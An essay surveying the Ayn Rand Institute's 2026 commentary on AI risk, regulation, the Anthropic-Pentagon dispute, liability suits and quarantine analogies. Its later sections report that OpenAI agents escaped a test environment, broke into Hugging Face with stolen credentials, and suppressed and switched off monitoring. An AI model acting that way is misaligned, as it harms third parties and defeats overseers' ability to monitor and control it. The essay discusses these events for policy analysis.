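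Bayer replies that it was not evident to the Greeks. Socrates and Plato treated ethics as the study of the virtues a person needs to be happy. Aristotle included the good of family and friends in a flourishing life but said that "we must impose some limit". Bayer finds no new observation that would explain the change between Aristotle and Sidgwick, so he attributes it to the rise of Christianity. Singer even quotes Thomas Aquinas, who was quoting St Ambrose, on the duty to give bread to the hungry.

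Bayer has continued this argument. In *Religious Skeptics Should Question Their Moral Theology*, Bayer (2023) urged secular readers to give up conventional morality along with God, and called the appeal to impartiality an "uncritical parochialism unworthy of science". In May 2026 the Ayn Rand Institute released his interview with Bart Ehrman, a historian of early Christianity, about Ehrman's book on how Christianity changed the conscience of the West.

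The usual objection is that a belief can have a bad origin and still be true. Many early astronomers were also astrologers, but their records of the planets were still accurate. Bayer can partly answer this because, as he presents it, Singer's only support for Sidgwick's principle is that it seems obvious. If a Christian culture would make the principle seem obvious whether or not it was true, then its seeming obvious is not evidence for it. Singer can't easily reject this reasoning, because he uses it himself against our feelings about the drowning child.

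This would leave the principle without support but wouldn't show that it is false. Its defenders also have other arguments. For example, they ask what makes my pain matter more than yours, apart from its being mine. Bayer's history is also incomplete, because similar ideas appeared outside Christianity. In China in the fifth century BC, long before Christianity, Mozi taught that people should care about other families and states as they do about their own. Bayer himself complains that Parfit found support for his view of the self in the words of the Buddha.

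Bayer's method could also weaken his own argument. He relies on readers finding longtermism absurd, but that intuition has a history too. If upbringing discredits Singer's sense that impartiality is obvious, it may also discredit our sense that caring about the year 10,000 is ridiculous.

### An opponent of utilitarianism who fears extinction

Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) divides these risks into malicious use, competitive races, accidents within organisations, and AI systems that escape control. TIME reports that Hendrycks predicts an international AI arms race would have an 80% chance of causing a catastrophe that could kill all or most of humanity.

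Like Bayer, Hendrycks also attacks utilitarianism. Utilitarians hold that we should maximise total happiness, and they needn't care whether humans or machines experience it. In *Suicidal Compassion*, Hendrycks (2026) warns that utilitarians at AI companies imagine a universe full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to create it. Bayer similarly wrote in 2023 that some longtermists want to prepare the way for digital beings capable of unimaginable happiness.

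Hendrycks and Bayer agree that this way of thinking can lead people to treat living humans as expendable. Hendrycks sees this as another reason to fear what AI companies may do. His position refutes the suggestion that fear of extinction must come from this kind of altruism. It also shows that utilitarian altruism doesn't reliably lead to caution. Someone who adds up happiness across the universe might want a pause, to protect all the humans who could live later, or might want to build the successors as soon as possible.

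A good utilitarian reply to Hendrycks is that a machine with arbitrary goals would not try to fill the universe with happiness, so even someone who would welcome artificial successors must solve the alignment problem first. Not all effective altruists took offence at the essay. One recommended it to the movement as well-informed in *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s*, and said that effective altruists need to have an answer ready if they want a hearing.

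### The Pope's encyclical

Noonan is a columnist who borrowed from Genesis, and Singer is an atheist whose views Bayer infers to be religious. In 2026 ARI had an openly religious statement about AI to respond to, the Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026). The Pope signed it on 15 May, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's letter on the condition of industrial workers. The Vatican released the new encyclical ten days later.

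Bayer and O'Leary (2026) discussed the encyclical on 5 June in an ARI podcast episode titled *The Pope's Screed Against Human Intelligence*. They covered its dependence on religious morality, its "faith-based moral concepts", its appeal to fear and resentment, and its hostility to human intelligence. Their list of topics begins with "Valid questions, backwards approach", so they seem to grant that the Pope is asking about real issues. They recommended reading "Requiem for Man", Rand's attack on a 1967 encyclical by Paul VI. ARI had used the same essay against Pope Francis in an episode about property and the duty to share wealth with the poor (New Ideal, 2020).

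The charge of hostility doesn't fit the encyclical well. In *Pope Leo’s First AI Encyclical*, Levin finds that Leo gives more space to AI's harms than to its benefits but is "clearly not anti-AI or Luddite". Leo sees great potential in AI for both good and ill, and calls on the whole world to help direct it. He writes mostly about present technology and never explicitly mentions artificial general intelligence (AI broadly superior to humans).

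Leo is an odd ally for the doomsayers. He holds that AI is not neutral, because it takes on the character of the people who design, fund, regulate and use it, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares fear that a powerful system will have aims that none of those people chose. An atheist could agree with Leo, and so could an Objectivist who thinks that engineers deserve moral credit for what they make.

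## The 2026 podcasts: regulation, the Pentagon dispute and AI companies' public relations

Between February and June 2026, ARI released four podcast episodes about efforts to control AI or the companies that make it. ARI published only the episodes' topics, so the readings it recommended are the best guide to the reasoning in them.

### Self-driving cars

In February, Robertas Bakula and Mazza discussed opposition to self-driving cars in the Ayn Rand Institute's *Fear of Progress* (2026). The episode's topics include the cars' safety, the cost of accidents, the fear of lost jobs and a "common man" argument. ARI illustrated it with pictures of Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, and Josh Hawley, a Republican senator who opposes them.

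The only recommended reading is "The Divine Right of Stagnation", a 1963 essay by Nathaniel Branden, then Rand's closest associate. Branden built on Rand's view that human beings live by thinking and producing. Under capitalism, he argued, other people's improvements keep making old skills and products obsolete. Someone who asks the government for protection from a new machine is therefore claiming a right to stand still, which the government can grant only by forcing others to stand still too.

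That is a reasonable reply to a taxi driver who wants the law to preserve his job, but a pedestrian who is afraid of being run over needs to see a safety record. John Stossel offered one in July in Reason, a libertarian magazine, citing data that Waymo has far fewer claims for injury and property damage. Such data exist because crashes are common, mostly small, and leave someone able to make a claim. ARI therefore has a strong case on self-driving cars. People who want to pause AI because they fear extinction also need a safety record, like the pedestrian, but nobody can show them a comparable one.

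### Anthropic's refusal

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to require that its new contracts allow "all lawful use" of technology. Anthropic had negotiated two exceptions that ruled out using its model Claude for lethal autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic until the end of the week to drop them, and it refused. Brookings' *Does the Anthropic–Pentagon feud mean the end of responsible AI?* (2026) reports that Hegseth then labelled the company a "supply-chain risk", which excludes a vendor from government contracts and restricts its work for other contractors. Anthropic sued over the label, which the government had apparently never applied to an American company before.

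Hegseth had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic hand over its technology. Valerie Wirtschafter, a Brookings fellow, pointed out that the two threats contradict each other, since Claude can't be both essential to the military and a danger to it. Anthropic was willing to do military work, and said Claude was the only frontier model on the department's classified systems. It objected to autonomous weapons on the grounds that Claude was not reliable enough to choose targets without human involvement.

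Ben Bayer and Mazza discussed the standoff on 6 March. The Ayn Rand Institute (2026) lists "Anthropic's reasoning", "Authoritarian threats" and "Moral sanction" among the topics, along with a talk by Rand that it has since put online for the first time. In the Ayn Rand Institute's *Now Online*, the junior fellow Ricardo Pinto introduces the talk by asking whether scientists only supply the means to society's ends or should also judge those ends, a question he thinks the dispute has revived.

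In *To Young Scientists*, Rand (1962) told students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that they must judge how their work would be used. She was attacking the doctrine that people can use reason to discover facts but not to decide what those facts should be used for. She argued that scientists who believe this will build a hydrogen bomb and let someone else decide, based on feelings, where to drop it. Rand compared them to a soldier who takes a job with Murder, Inc., a gang of contract killers, and says he is only practising his trade. She urged the students never to make munitions for any Attila, "actual or potential, foreign or domestic".

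The speakers clearly support Anthropic's right to set conditions, and even treat thinking about them as a duty. They don't settle whether Anthropic chose the right ones. ARI is not pacifist; two weeks later it released an episode called *Trump Is Fighting for American Freedom Overseas While Killing It at Home*. It also recommended Bayer's attack on effective altruism alongside the Anthropic episode, presumably because of the company's links with that movement. So the speakers may have defended Anthropic's freedom to refuse while disliking its reasons.

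Supporters of AI regulation condemned the Pentagon too. Wiblin (2026), in *Are Anthropic and its supporters hypocritical, naive, and anti-democratic?*, says he has spent years calling for more government oversight, and warns that the label could "effectively murder Anthropic". The lawyer Alan Raul, in the Berkman Klein Center's *Trump’s Anthropic Ban Is Lawless. Congress Must Respond with a Law* (2026), wants Congress to plan for catastrophic risks, including AI "going rogue". Wiblin and Raul can consistently support laws that Congress passes in advance for every company while opposing an official's punishment of one company over a contract. Objectivists reject both such laws and such punishment as uses of force, but the Pentagon's behaviour is evidence only against arbitrary punishment.

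Rand ended her talk by discussing the survival of mankind, so she accepted that a technology could threaten everyone. Her remedy was to make every government "only a policeman protecting individual rights", so that no gang could seize the power to start a nuclear war. That remedy assumes that somebody has to decide to use the weapon. Yudkowsky and Soares fear a disaster that nobody decides on, which a peaceful capitalist society could cause by accident.

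Her talk does offer arguments against some ways of enforcing a pause. She called world government "one neck ready for one leash", and she despised Western scientists who favoured unilateral disarmament. Someone who shares these views would distrust a global AI authority and object to a pause that only America observed. Both objections are serious problems for supporters of a pause, however great the danger is.

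### Apologising for AI

In April, Bayer, Mazza and Tristan de Liège discussed AI companies' campaigns to calm public fears. The Ayn Rand Institute (2026) separates "valid marketing problems" from an "invalid inequality concern" and "invalid regulatory concerns", and lists "special problems" about misuse. The last topic is "Altruism as appeasement", the title of an essay by Rand about able people who are resented for their ability. Rand thought they try to placate those who resent them by professing to serve others, and so concede that their ability needs an excuse.

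This is close to Rand's idea of the sanction of the victim, the moral approval that productive people give to those who condemn or exploit them. ARI recommended its reference entry on the idea alongside the March episode. In *Atlas Shrugged*, the steelmaker Hank Rearden is tried for illegally selling his own metal. He refuses to defend himself because his prosecutors need him to act as if their court were just, and the judges suspend his fine.

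ARI has judged other rich men by this standard. In May it credited the financier Ken Griffin with a "courageous defense of the American dream" against New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, but also discussed "Griffin's concession". Later that month Bakula and Onkar Ghate praised Jeff Bezos's "admirable mind" and listed "collectivist defense of profit" as another topic. An AI company that justifies itself by promising to benefit all humanity is open to the same criticism.

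Rearden is innocent, though, and the idea applies only to innocent people. A company that says its models may be dangerous might be appeasing its critics or telling the truth, and one has to examine the models to find out. A company that hid a danger it knew about would be violating its customers' rights by committing fraud, so the advice to stop apologising is good only for companies that have nothing to disclose.

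### Control from the left and the right

On 16 June, Bakula and Mazza discussed the AI wealth fund of Senator Bernie Sanders, a socialist, and the Republican White House's order against Anthropic. ARI called both part of a "crusade to control AI". Lawfare, a legal affairs site, reported in October that the Commerce Department had used export controls on 12 June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and that the models returned on 1 July.

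The Ayn Rand Institute (2026) lists "Is there 'collective knowledge'?" among the topics. People who want the public to own part of AI often argue that the models learned from what humanity as a whole has written, so humanity should share the profits. Rand answers this in *The Fountainhead*, whose hero says that there is no such thing as a collective brain. Individuals wrote every sentence that a model learned from. But Rand also strongly defended copyright, so those individuals may have a claim against the companies. Her argument is stronger against a fund for everyone than against payments to authors.

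Two other topics are "fear-mongering about security" and "fear-mongering about jobless future". According to Wirtschafter, the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, had spent months accusing Anthropic of trying to capture its regulators through fear-mongering. In June, ARI made the same charge in an episode about the White House's own order against Anthropic. Five weeks after the recording, OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The fear that a frontier model could be a security problem therefore had more basis than "fear-mongering" suggests, though the break-in doesn't show that the order was wise.

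Other free-market groups took similar positions that year. Adam Thierer observes in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that every major technological revolution brings calls for the government to manage or own the technology, in the name of safety, jobs or shared wealth. Londono (2026) writes in the libertarian Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* that the government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits, which puts free expression at risk. One could accept that point and still want an AI regulator with powers narrowly defined by law.

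### Courts instead of regulators

ARI wants AI companies to be subject to the law. In the Objectivist view, the police and the courts should act against anyone who uses force, commits fraud or injures others through negligence. In a 1970 essay that touches on pollution, Rand went further and accepted that the law can hold a man responsible for creating a physical danger that extends beyond his own property, if it is proved.

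Liability has advantages over licensing. A court looks at a particular defendant and at evidence of what it did, and companies that harm nobody don't have to ask permission. The prospect of paying damages also makes companies careful. A company with a one in a hundred chance of causing $1 billion of damage can expect to pay $10 million on average, so it should be willing to spend up to that much to remove the risk, even if no official knows how to do so.

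California is now trying something like this. On 16 November its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta accuses the company of misleading the public about safety and of knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards. He calls this conduct a public nuisance, and wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up the profits it made from them. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that it has since published technical reports and strengthened its safeguards.

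An Objectivist could accept the deception claim if Bonta proves that OpenAI sold its products by lying about them. The nuisance claim is harder to accept because Hugging Face, the direct victim, could sue for its own losses, whereas Bonta is suing on behalf of the public, partly over harm that may happen later. If he wins, a judge will tell an AI company how to develop its models, which is regulation through the courts. Yet Rand's remark about physical danger seems to permit some regulation of this kind, since a system that breaks into other people's servers has gone beyond its owner's property.

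Florida's June 2026 suit over harm from OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, is closer to the ordinary kind. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists claims including negligence, fraudulent misrepresentation and strict liability, under which a defendant pays for harm even if it was careful. A court applying strict liability would not have to decide what careful AI development looks like, but Objectivists may find it unjust to make careful developers pay.

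Negligence cases depend largely on whether a reasonable company would have foreseen the harm. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable". Whatever the court decides about the July attack, AI companies cannot easily claim to be surprised by the next such attack. Courts learn from accidents in this way, which is a good argument for relying on them. But they can learn only from accidents that people survive, and they learn slowly. Bonta filed his suit almost four months after OpenAI announced the attack, and a verdict could take years.

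### Damages nobody can collect

Liability is useless against extinction, but it also fails well short of that, because a company can't pay more than it owns. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. Take a company worth $100 billion, with a one in a thousand chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster. The expected harm to others is

$10,000,000,000,000 × 0.001 = $10,000,000,000.

The most it can expect to pay is

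$100,000,000,000 × 0.001 = $100,000,000.

Fear of lawsuits gives this company a reason to spend $100 million on preventing a risk that costs everyone else $10 billion.

Fear of their own extinction doesn't give executives enough reason to be careful, though a defender of liability could rightly say that no fine would frighten them more. It gives them no special reason to worry about disasters they would survive. Even when the risk is extinction, a company that slows down bears all of the lost business itself, and a rival may build the dangerous system anyway. Executives who wrongly believe their product is safe won't feel the threat at all.

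To improve the incentive, courts could award punitive damages after smaller accidents that could have been much worse, as the law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed. Companies would then pay for the risk they took while they can still afford to. Governments could also require AI companies to carry insurance. Objectivists would probably reject both proposals, since Weil's damages would charge a company for a disaster that didn't happen, and compulsory insurance would in effect be a licence to operate.

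ARI can't consistently say that it is always wrong for the government to act before harm occurs, because in 2020 it defended early action against disease. There are still practical arguments for waiting, such as that early rules may fit later technology badly.

### What counts as a threat

Ghate, in *A Pro-Freedom Approach to Infectious Disease*, ARI's white paper of June 2020, argues that someone who carries a severe enough disease is an "active threat" to other people's rights, and that government must end the threat. ARI's *We Can Protect Liberty While Combating Pandemics* calls this function "indispensable". The common cold falls well below Ghate's threshold, Ebola far above it, and Covid above it as well. He would have the law set the threshold by asking:

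- how contagious the disease is, and by what means it spreads;
- how much damage it does, on average and in the worst cases;
- how much immunity people already have;
- how easily they can protect themselves.

For a new disease, officials should ask which known disease it most resembles.

How much evidence Ghate requires depends on what the government wants to do. He compares this to criminal law, where the police need less evidence to search a house than a court needs to imprison someone for life. To test a traveller, the government might need to know only that she comes from a region with an outbreak, but it needs more evidence to confine a whole household. Ghate would also let the government forbid landowners in malarial regions to keep standing water, even if their mosquitoes have not yet infected anyone.

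Ghate rejects lockdowns because they confine people without specific evidence against them. He also refuses to let officials balance one person's life against another's livelihood. *Pandemic Ethics* (2020), a guest post on the University of Oxford's Practical Ethics blog, uses that kind of weighing to support a restriction on freedom, arguing that a high likelihood of harm to others can outweigh the value of doing as one likes. The two positions are closer than they look, because Ghate's threshold depends on how bad a disease is and how hard it is to avoid, and someone still has to weigh those things when writing the law.

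ARI's 2026 episodes on AI don't recommend the white paper, and ARI's writers have not applied Ghate's rules to AI, though the comparison is a natural one. The rules cover pathogens that people create by accident, so it makes no difference that a dangerous model would be man-made or that nobody intended the danger. A model that has escaped its test environment and broken into another company's servers looks like a confirmed carrier. OpenAI's agents did this in July, using stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw, so their victim could hardly have protected itself. If Ghate's reasoning carries over, the government could order a developer to isolate such a model. It could also require tests of other models with similar abilities, as it could for travellers from an outbreak region. Isolating software confines no one, so it should arguably require less evidence than quarantining a family.

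The analogy is weaker for extinction. Ghate would judge a new threat by its likeness to known ones, and no known technology has come close to killing everyone. The best existing evidence concerns reckless hacking. That evidence might justify strict rules about hacking, but not a claim that the next model will end humanity. The moratorium on all powerful systems that the pause letter proposed would resemble a lockdown, because it would stop developers whose models had shown no sign of danger. The Ayn Rand Institute's *Discussing the New Laws Needed to Combat Pandemics* (2020) says lockdowns are unjustifiable even when nobody knows how far a disease has spread.

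However, Ghate lets the government quarantine people who have been near a carrier when no one can establish that they are uninfected. This could matter for AI because tests of a model may be unreliable. Bonta's complaint cites a report by OpenAI that agents working inside the company were able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring. If a developer trained a new model the same way as one that had caused harm, and no test could clear it, Ghate's rule would keep it isolated until someone showed that it was safe, with the burden of proof on the developer. A quarantine for disease ends after the incubation period, but software has no such period, so a model could stay isolated indefinitely unless researchers found a better test.
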